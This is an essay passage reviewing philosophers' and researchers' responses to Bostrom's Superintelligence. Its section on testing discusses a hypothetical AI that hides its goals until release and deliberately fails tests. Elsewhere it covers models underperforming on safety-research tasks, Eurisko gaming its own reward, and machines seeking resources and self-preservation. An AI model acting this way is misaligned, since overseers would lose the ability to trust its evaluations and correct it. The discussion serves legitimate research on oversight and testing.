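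Mark Bishop, a computer scientist, makes a stronger claim than Searle about what machines can do. Müller reports his argument that machines can never, in principle, reach superintelligence because they will lack conscious experience, understanding and insight. Bishop would rather people worried about risks that are certainly coming, such as military uses of AI. His argument depends on what "understanding" means. If it means an inner experience, a machine could lack it and still outdo people at planning or persuasion, so the argument fails for the same reason as Searle's. If it means an ability to solve certain problems, Bishop is predicting what machines will be unable to do, and their performance can prove him wrong. Müller himself thinks either Bishop or Bostrom might be mistaken, so researchers should study the consequences of superintelligence while taking the arguments against it seriously.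 He compares the risk to a 3% chance that a plane will crash, which would be reason enough to get off.

### Floridi's two churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, an essay for the spring 2015 issue of the same newsletter, Floridi criticizes both sides of the debate, which he describes as a quarrel between two churches. The Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that people alive now must prevent this or make sure it turns out well. The AItheists, among whom he counts Searle, believe that computers only shuffle symbols, so real AI is impossible and there is nothing to discuss. The H.A.L in the title stands for "Humanity At Large", which he considers the real problem.

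Floridi says that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible". The idea contains no contradiction, but neither does the idea that an unknown relative has died and left you ten million dollars. He dismisses it for two main reasons. First, nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. Second, exponential growth, such as the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, does not go on for ever. He illustrates this with a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 and calculated that turkeys would dwarf the planet within 6,000 years.

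The turkey example is a good objection to forecasts that simply extend a past trend. Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff relies instead on machines improving machines, which is open to other objections. The point about engineering was stronger in 2015 than it is today, because developers have since built language models that write, program and reason about many subjects without first working out how the brain does these things.

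Floridi also concedes that people would be in deep trouble if some kind of superintelligence appeared, though he adds that the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. Bostrom's main argument is conditional in the same way, so the two disagree mostly about probability. Floridi ridicules the possibility, but estimating its probability would have been more useful. A survey by Müller and Bostrom found that technical experts put the chance of machines surpassing people in nearly all respects by 2050 at over 50%. Such surveys are weak evidence, but they make it hard to treat superintelligence as no more likely than the Horsemen.

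Floridi also complains that worry about superintelligence is "irresponsibly distracting". He calls it a rich-world preoccupation that draws attention from famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. He argues that machines "no cleverer than a toaster" already do more and more things better than people, and change how people think about privacy, friendship and political power. He thinks the serious risk is that people will misuse them. All of this could be true and Bostrom could still be right, unless attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which Floridi assumes without giving evidence.

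Searle had thought that Floridi believed in true AI, which Floridi denied. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, Floridi called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" and attacked his division of the world into the observer relative and the observer independent. He wrote that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, yet sand is never food. Searle replied that Floridi's claim about information was false if it meant that the world itself is made of information, and trivial if it meant only that our concepts of the world are. Neither discussed Bostrom in this exchange.

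Floridi backed his scepticism with a bet. On 16 July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. In this test a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Floridi, who hates aubergine, promised to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, before 16 July 2018. No program ever won the medal, so Floridi won his bet. A language model has since passed a short text version of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the human 73% of the time.

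### Testing a machine that may be pretending

Critics of Bostrom proposed to keep a new AI in a closed environment, test it repeatedly in simulations of real situations, and release it only if it behaved well throughout. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn (pp. 116–119). A machine with unfriendly goals would realise that it had to behave well to be released, and would show its real goals only when nobody could stop it. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it was, or even accept being shut down if it expected the programmers to build a successor with similar goals.

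Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, noticed a similar answer in the philosophy of religion. One familiar argument against God's existence begins with suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Since no greater good seems to require this suffering, probably none does, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the inference from "seems" to "is". They argue that humans know so little about what goods and evils there are that God may well have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom rejects a similar inference, from an AI's seeming benevolence to its actual benevolence, on the grounds that its mind could plan further ahead than we can follow.

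Danaher, a sympathetic critic, says he wants to "debug" the case for AI risk and that legitimate concerns about it can easily survive his criticisms. He is troubled by how far the doubt extends. A sceptical theist who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death should apparently wonder whether rescuing the child would frustrate some greater good. The treacherous turn concerns only AI, but it may have a similar effect there. If a machine can hide its intelligence, perhaps one already has. To show how odd this is, Danaher suggests that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be biding its time.

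Danaher thinks one could draw either of two conclusions. The first is that the idea is absurd, and Bostrom should abandon or revise it. Engineers constantly judge machines by their past behaviour, and this has worked reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom to David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume had a point, but everyone rightly ignores it in daily life. On this view, AI risk would still be real, and careful testing would remain a sensible way to deal with it.

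Danaher's other possible conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is. People would then have reason to stop AI research altogether and hope that no existing system had already turned against people. The benefits of AI would not be much reassurance, because nobody could tell whether a machine that was useful now would be good for humanity in the long run. Danaher adds that this doubt may be more reasonable about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas testers see only how an AI behaves in a contrived environment. Danaher does not choose between the two conclusions. He asks the participants in the debate to settle how probable a scenario must be before it deserves weight, and suggests that they have set the standard absurdly low.

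How much passing tests can reassure us depends on how often a treacherous machine would give itself away. Suppose testers start with a 10% suspicion that a machine is treacherous, and a harmless machine would pass every test. If a treacherous machine gives itself away in one test out of ten, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing fifty in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty passes should then reduce the suspicion from 10% to about 0.06%. But if a treacherous machine never gives itself away, it would pass every test just as a harmless one would, so the suspicion should stay at 10% however many tests the machine passes.

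So the comparison with Hume is not quite fair to Bostrom. Bostrom's doubt is narrower than Hume's, which extends even to whether the sun will rise. It applies to a machine that benefits from passing a test and knows how to pass. Nobody needed to suspect a self-driving car in 2015, because the chance that it could plan to deceive its testers was close to zero before any testing began. Danaher's criticism is stronger where Bostrom describes a machine that can deceive perfectly. Bostrom does mention a brief period when an AI has just thought of deceiving people and has not yet covered its tracks (p. 282), but he suggests that it might cover them quickly. The value of testing would depend on how long that period lasts and how many mistakes the machine makes during it.

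A cruder kind of concealment would be easier to catch. A model might, for example, quietly do worse work when its developers call a task safety research than when they call a similar task ordinary programming. A tester who saw only the lower scores would underestimate the model's abilities, which is one of the errors Bostrom warned about. But a tester who gave it matched tasks under both descriptions would see the gap. If a model behaved this way, it would be harder to call Bostrom's suspicion of test results absurd.

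Such a gap would not show that the model had a long-term plan to seize power. Its training might have left it worse at anything that looked like safety research. And a model that held back equally under both descriptions would show no gap.

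## Did academic discussion move from the singularity to the control problem?

Between 2010 and 2012, much of the writing on the "singularity" by Chalmers and in *Singularity Hypotheses* was about whether to expect one. By the end of 2016, researchers who worried about superintelligent machines seldom used the word, and many were asking how to give such a machine acceptable goals. Bostrom's book seems to have strengthened this change more than it caused it, because some of the new work was in print before the book came out in July 2014.

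### A volume that began before the book

Müller describes *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* as the first edited volume on its subject. It grew out of AGI-Impacts, a conference he and Bostrom organised in Oxford in December 2012. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with broad abilities like a person's. In the editorial to the journal issue that followed, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), Müller reports that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. So many authors wrote about dangers that he dropped the word "impacts" from the issue's title. The papers went online in April and May 2014.

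Müller says the *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* issue of the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence (2014) drew about 20,000 downloads in its first year, which led the publisher to suggest a book. The issue's contents page lists about 22,500 downloads and views up to 9 June 2015, of which 17,559 were for Omohundro's article. Omohundro argued that a machine built only to win at chess might break into computers and rob banks to get more resources. The papers by Brundage, Yampolskiy, Potapov and Rodionov, and Kornai, which deal most directly with a machine's values, had 829 downloads and views in total.

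Müller added two chapters for the book. One is Bishop's case against superintelligence, *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. The other, Dewey's *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), supposes that each AI project carries a risk *r* of catastrophe, so humanity's chance of surviving *n* projects is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 1% per project, the chance of surviving a hundred projects is about 37%. One safe project is therefore not enough, and somebody has to end the dangerous period. Dewey adds that many projects may be unable or unwilling to pay for a solution to the "control problem". He was a colleague of Bostrom's, so his use of the term doesn't show that it had spread far.

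### Can a machine learn values, or prove them?

Brundage's chapter, *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), examines proposals to constrain intelligent systems by building ethics into them. He finds several inherent limits to this approach, which Müller's editorial describes as serious and deeply rooted in the nature of ethics. If Brundage is right, better programming alone would not remove them.

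Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* starts from 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward centres until they died. He asks whether machines would do something similar, and gives two examples from Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could change its own rules. One night Eurisko began to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and found that it could meet this goal by doing nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that looked for successful rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it seemed partly responsible for everything good that happened.

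Lenat solved this by putting the reward code where Eurisko could not change it. Yampolskiy expects that to work for early machines but not for a superintelligent one, which might break the protection or persuade someone else to break it. He reviews several other remedies and concludes that the problem is unsolved. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can corrupt its own standard of success without planning to deceive, but much weaker evidence about what a machine would do to people who stood in its way.

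Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose that rewards should only start off a machine's learning. The "infant" machine would work out what the rewards had in common and come to value those states of the world for themselves. They tested a small part of this idea with a standard learning program. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and revises the estimate after each step:

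*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action, α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight given to the future. One state in the test was dangerous, but the program's ordinary rewards gave no sign of this. During an early period the experimenters added "social" rewards that did. They then saved the estimates as *Q*′, changed the ordinary rewards at random and stopped the social ones. From then on, the program could add a fraction of *Q*′ to its reward at every step:

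*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + (1 − γ)*wQ*′(*s*, *a*) + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The weight *w* sets how much the early lessons count, and the factor 1 − γ is there because *Q*′ is already a total over many future steps. The experimenters measured how often the program still took actions that led to the dangerous state and report that the approach is feasible in this simple setting. But they knew in advance which state was dangerous, so the test did not address the difficulty of finding out what people value.

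Potapov and Rodionov also think there is no need to worry about an infant machine making dangerous plans, because it does not yet understand the world well enough to do so. That is reasonable if its values mature at least as fast as its abilities, though a fast takeoff would leave little time for its values to mature.

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, wants something stronger than learned values. He hopes to bind machines to a minimum of morality by mathematical proof, just as no machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass because mathematicians have proved it impossible. He estimates that safety requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits, so he relies on proof rather than on locks or switches.

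The proof would come from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's 1978 argument, which belongs to the Kantian tradition. It begins with an agent that acts for some purpose and therefore regards that purpose as good. Acting for any purpose requires freedom and well-being, so the agent must regard these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. The agent's only ground for this claim is that it acts for purposes, so any other agent that does the same must have the same right.

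Kornai says that Gewirth's argument would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to follow it, if someone could show that it has no errors. He does not say that anyone has. The full version runs to 380 pages, and critics such as Kai Nielsen are sure it contains an error. A likely one is the step from needing freedom to having a right to it. A paperclip machine could agree that it needs freedom and resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, without claiming a right to anything.

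Even a perfect proof that violating rights is inconsistent would not make it impossible for a machine to violate them, in the way that geometry makes it impossible to square the circle. Kornai admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time. He also worries that machines might not recognise humans as agents of the relevant kind. His chapter is still useful, because it replaces a vague hope that intelligence brings goodness with an argument whose steps people can check.

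Kornai and Yampolskiy both submitted their papers in early 2013, more than a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. Kornai was answering Bostrom's 2012 article.

### When the word "singularity" lost favour

In his 2014 editorial, Müller wrote that "singularity" was "now pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for Chalmers's article and the debate that followed it. He associated the word with Kurzweil's predictions and with an ideology of technological optimism. No article in the issue used it to describe the future of AI, and only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title or subtitle. Bostrom's book was still in press, and the Singularity Institute had already renamed itself MIRI. Dewey's slides of May 2014, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, also leave the word out of their title. They list self-preservation and acquiring resources among the goals that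 would make an accident catastrophic.

Müller worked at Bostrom's institute, so he was hardly neutral. His call for papers also used the phrase "superintelligent machines", and authors may have followed its wording. Other philosophers kept using "singularity". Floridi attacked "Singularitarians" in 2015, Sheldon Richmond used "singularity" in his review for *Philosophy* that year, and Bishop put it in the title of his chapter. Müller himself later returned to the word in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, where he discusses superintelligence as something that might lead to a "singularity".

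So the word "singularity" had lost favour among researchers close to Bostrom before his book came out, and it never disappeared from philosophy. The book probably did more to give outsiders a new word, "superintelligence", than to displace the old one. In January 2015 the online magazine Edge published 186 short answers to the question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), including some by the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Andy Clark and Thomas Metzinger. The introduction says that older debates about whether computers can really think had led to new ones about how to deal with AI, and credits the term "superintelligence" to Bostrom. In *Minds and Machines* the same year, Danaher called the book the "apotheosis" of a growing academic literature on AI risk.

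By 2016 Müller saw a different divide emerging, between the "normal ethics" of AI, which dealt with topics such as military robots, and work on existential risks. He thought each side could learn from the other. Floridi's 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* shows how far apart they were. Floridi describes how Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to repeat hateful messages, and he tells readers to stop worrying about science fiction and focus on AI's actual problems.

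Müller also doubted whether rigorous work on superintelligence was possible yet, because nobody knew what form such a machine would take, and people might be unable to understand one far more intelligent than themselves. He feared that the field could come to resemble "theological speculation". This is a serious objection to detailed predictions of what a superintelligence would do, but a weaker one to work like Yampolskiy's on reward tampering, since researchers can look for that fault in simple programs.

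### What the experts expected

Müller's other 2016 collection, *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, contains the survey of experts he and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013, partly for use in Bostrom's book. Müller and Bostrom (2016) say in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they kept "singularity" out of the questions because the word would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

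For "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion", Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at two sets of conferences, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 (31%) responded. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median estimate that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

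In his editorial, Müller describes the survey as being about a machine that "surpasses human ability in nearly all respects". The standard in the questionnaire was much lower, so the survey supports an early date for superintelligence less than his summary suggests.

The sample also leaned towards believers. Participants in the Oxford AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, against 8% among the most cited authors. The two groups differed less over dates, with medians of 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to settle whether sceptics had stayed away. A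 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts received 2,778 responses, but its response rate was only 15%.

Only 20 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their discipline as philosophy, while 107 gave computer science, so the survey is poor evidence of what philosophers thought. The dates its respondents forecast are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasts in 2026 still disagreed widely. The AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best AI researchers in 2027, while a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave dates near 2050 for a broader milestone.

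### From value loading to alignment

The term "value loading" soon had to compete with "aligned". On 14 November 2014 Edge published *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell wanted the field to aim at intelligence that was "provably aligned with human values", and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine was still quoting the comment in 2016. MIRI also used the word in the title of a 2014 research agenda on "aligning superintelligence with human interests".

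"Loading" suggests that programmers put a set of values into a machine and are then finished. "Alignment", the newer term, describes how well a machine's goals fit what people want, and that fit may change as the machine learns. The term therefore suits machines that acquire their goals gradually, like those Potapov and Rodionov proposed.

By then, computer scientists were working on the problem with their own methods. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to design good goals for "arbitrarily intelligent agents". They propose a machine that uses its reward signal as evidence to learn what is valuable, instead of trying to maximize the reward. A constraint on the machine's actions removes its incentive to tamper with the signal. This proposal is close to the value learning in Bostrom's book and addresses the fault that Yampolskiy had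 described.

Wendell Wallach, a scholar of machine ethics at Yale, disliked the new vocabulary. In an abstract for a conference at New York University in October 2016, he wrote that there seemed to be a concerted effort to discard the languages of ethics in favour of "value alignment". He compared this to how the Enlightenment replaced "soul" with "self". His worry has some basis, because "alignment" can make the problem sound purely technical when somebody still has to decide whose values the machine should follow.

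### Conferences and a philosophy blog

NYU's 2016 conference, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, brought the subject to a leading philosophy department. Chalmers organised it with two other NYU philosophers, Ned Block and Matthew Liao. Their questions included how best to design AI that "aligns with human values", but the talks also covered autonomous weapons, driverless cars, sex robots and whether AI systems could have rights. Neither "singularity" nor "control problem" appears in the programme or abstracts. Bostrom spoke about politics and remarked that the technical challenges had "recently started to receive some attention".

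Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, gave the only talk whose abstract names Bostrom's book. He argued that on Bostrom's own assumptions, an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. If programmers cannot write complex goals into a machine, it must learn its final goals, and so must reason about them. Because software minds can copy themselves and exchange memories, there would be no sharp line between one mind and another. A machine that recognized this would have reason to treat others' goals impartially, and Petersen thinks reasoning about final goals in this way plausibly just is ethics.

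Petersen's argument is ingenious, but both steps are doubtful. A machine can reason about what its instructions mean without asking whether they are good, as a lawyer can with a contract. And if the lines between software minds are blurred, a machine might be impartial among its copies but not toward people.

Other meetings in 2016 were less concerned with the book. The University of Oxford held a workshop called *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* on 9 July, just before a major AI conference. Its topics included military drones. Searle and Floridi, who had quarrelled in *The New York Review of Books*, discussed AI at a conference that the magazine's foundation and the Norwegian foundation Fritt Ord held on 20 and 21 October. Floridi's notice of the recording, *A discussion about AI between John Searle and Luciano Floridi*, does not mention Bostrom. None of these events was a symposium on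 *Superintelligence* like the one the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published on Chalmers's article.

Some philosophers were unsure that the subject deserved this attention. In May 2016 the philosopher Brian Leiter posted a link on his widely read blog about the profession, under a heading that said a computer scientist wondered where the philosophers discussing AI were. Leiter wrote that Bostrom's work struck him as "a bit silly" and asked whether people couldn't just pull the plug. Chalmers replied that the issues were serious and Bostrom's work important, and referred Leiter to his own 2010 article. Leiter found Chalmers's account of the obstacles to a singularity a useful explanation of why one might not be very concerned.

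Another contributor gave a better answer to the question about pulling the plug. If a troublesome system also helped run the water supply, the electricity grid and food deliveries, turning it off would do great harm even if it did not resist. The thread has only eight comments, so it can't show what philosophers in general thought. But it does show that nearly two years after publication, a well-informed philosopher could dismiss the book apparently without having come across its reply to the most obvious objection.

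### What the citation figures can show

The available citation data are limited. By 9 June 2015, no paper in Müller's journal issue, including Omohundro's, had more than two citations in any of the three databases the journal reported. Those papers were only about a year old, and academic citations accumulate slowly. Danaher's article had 14 citations in Scopus by June 2026, a modest number for a paper almost eleven years old.

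These figures cover work around the book, so they do not show how many philosophers had cited *Superintelligence* itself by the end of 2016, or whether computer scientists cited it more. A current Google Scholar total would not show this either, because it combines all disciplines and years. It also counts a paper that disputes Bostrom's argument the same as one that only mentions the book in its first sentence. How much the book influenced philosophy, as distinct from computer science, is therefore unknown.

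Philosophers have since taken up the subject more directly. *Philosophical Studies* has published papers on AI safety, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* named catastrophic risk as its first research topic. AI ethics as a whole, however, has partly moved away from the subject. *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of a volume that came largely out of the NYU conference, finds that the field has turned from worries about "post-singularity machine intelligence" to privacy, fairness and bias.
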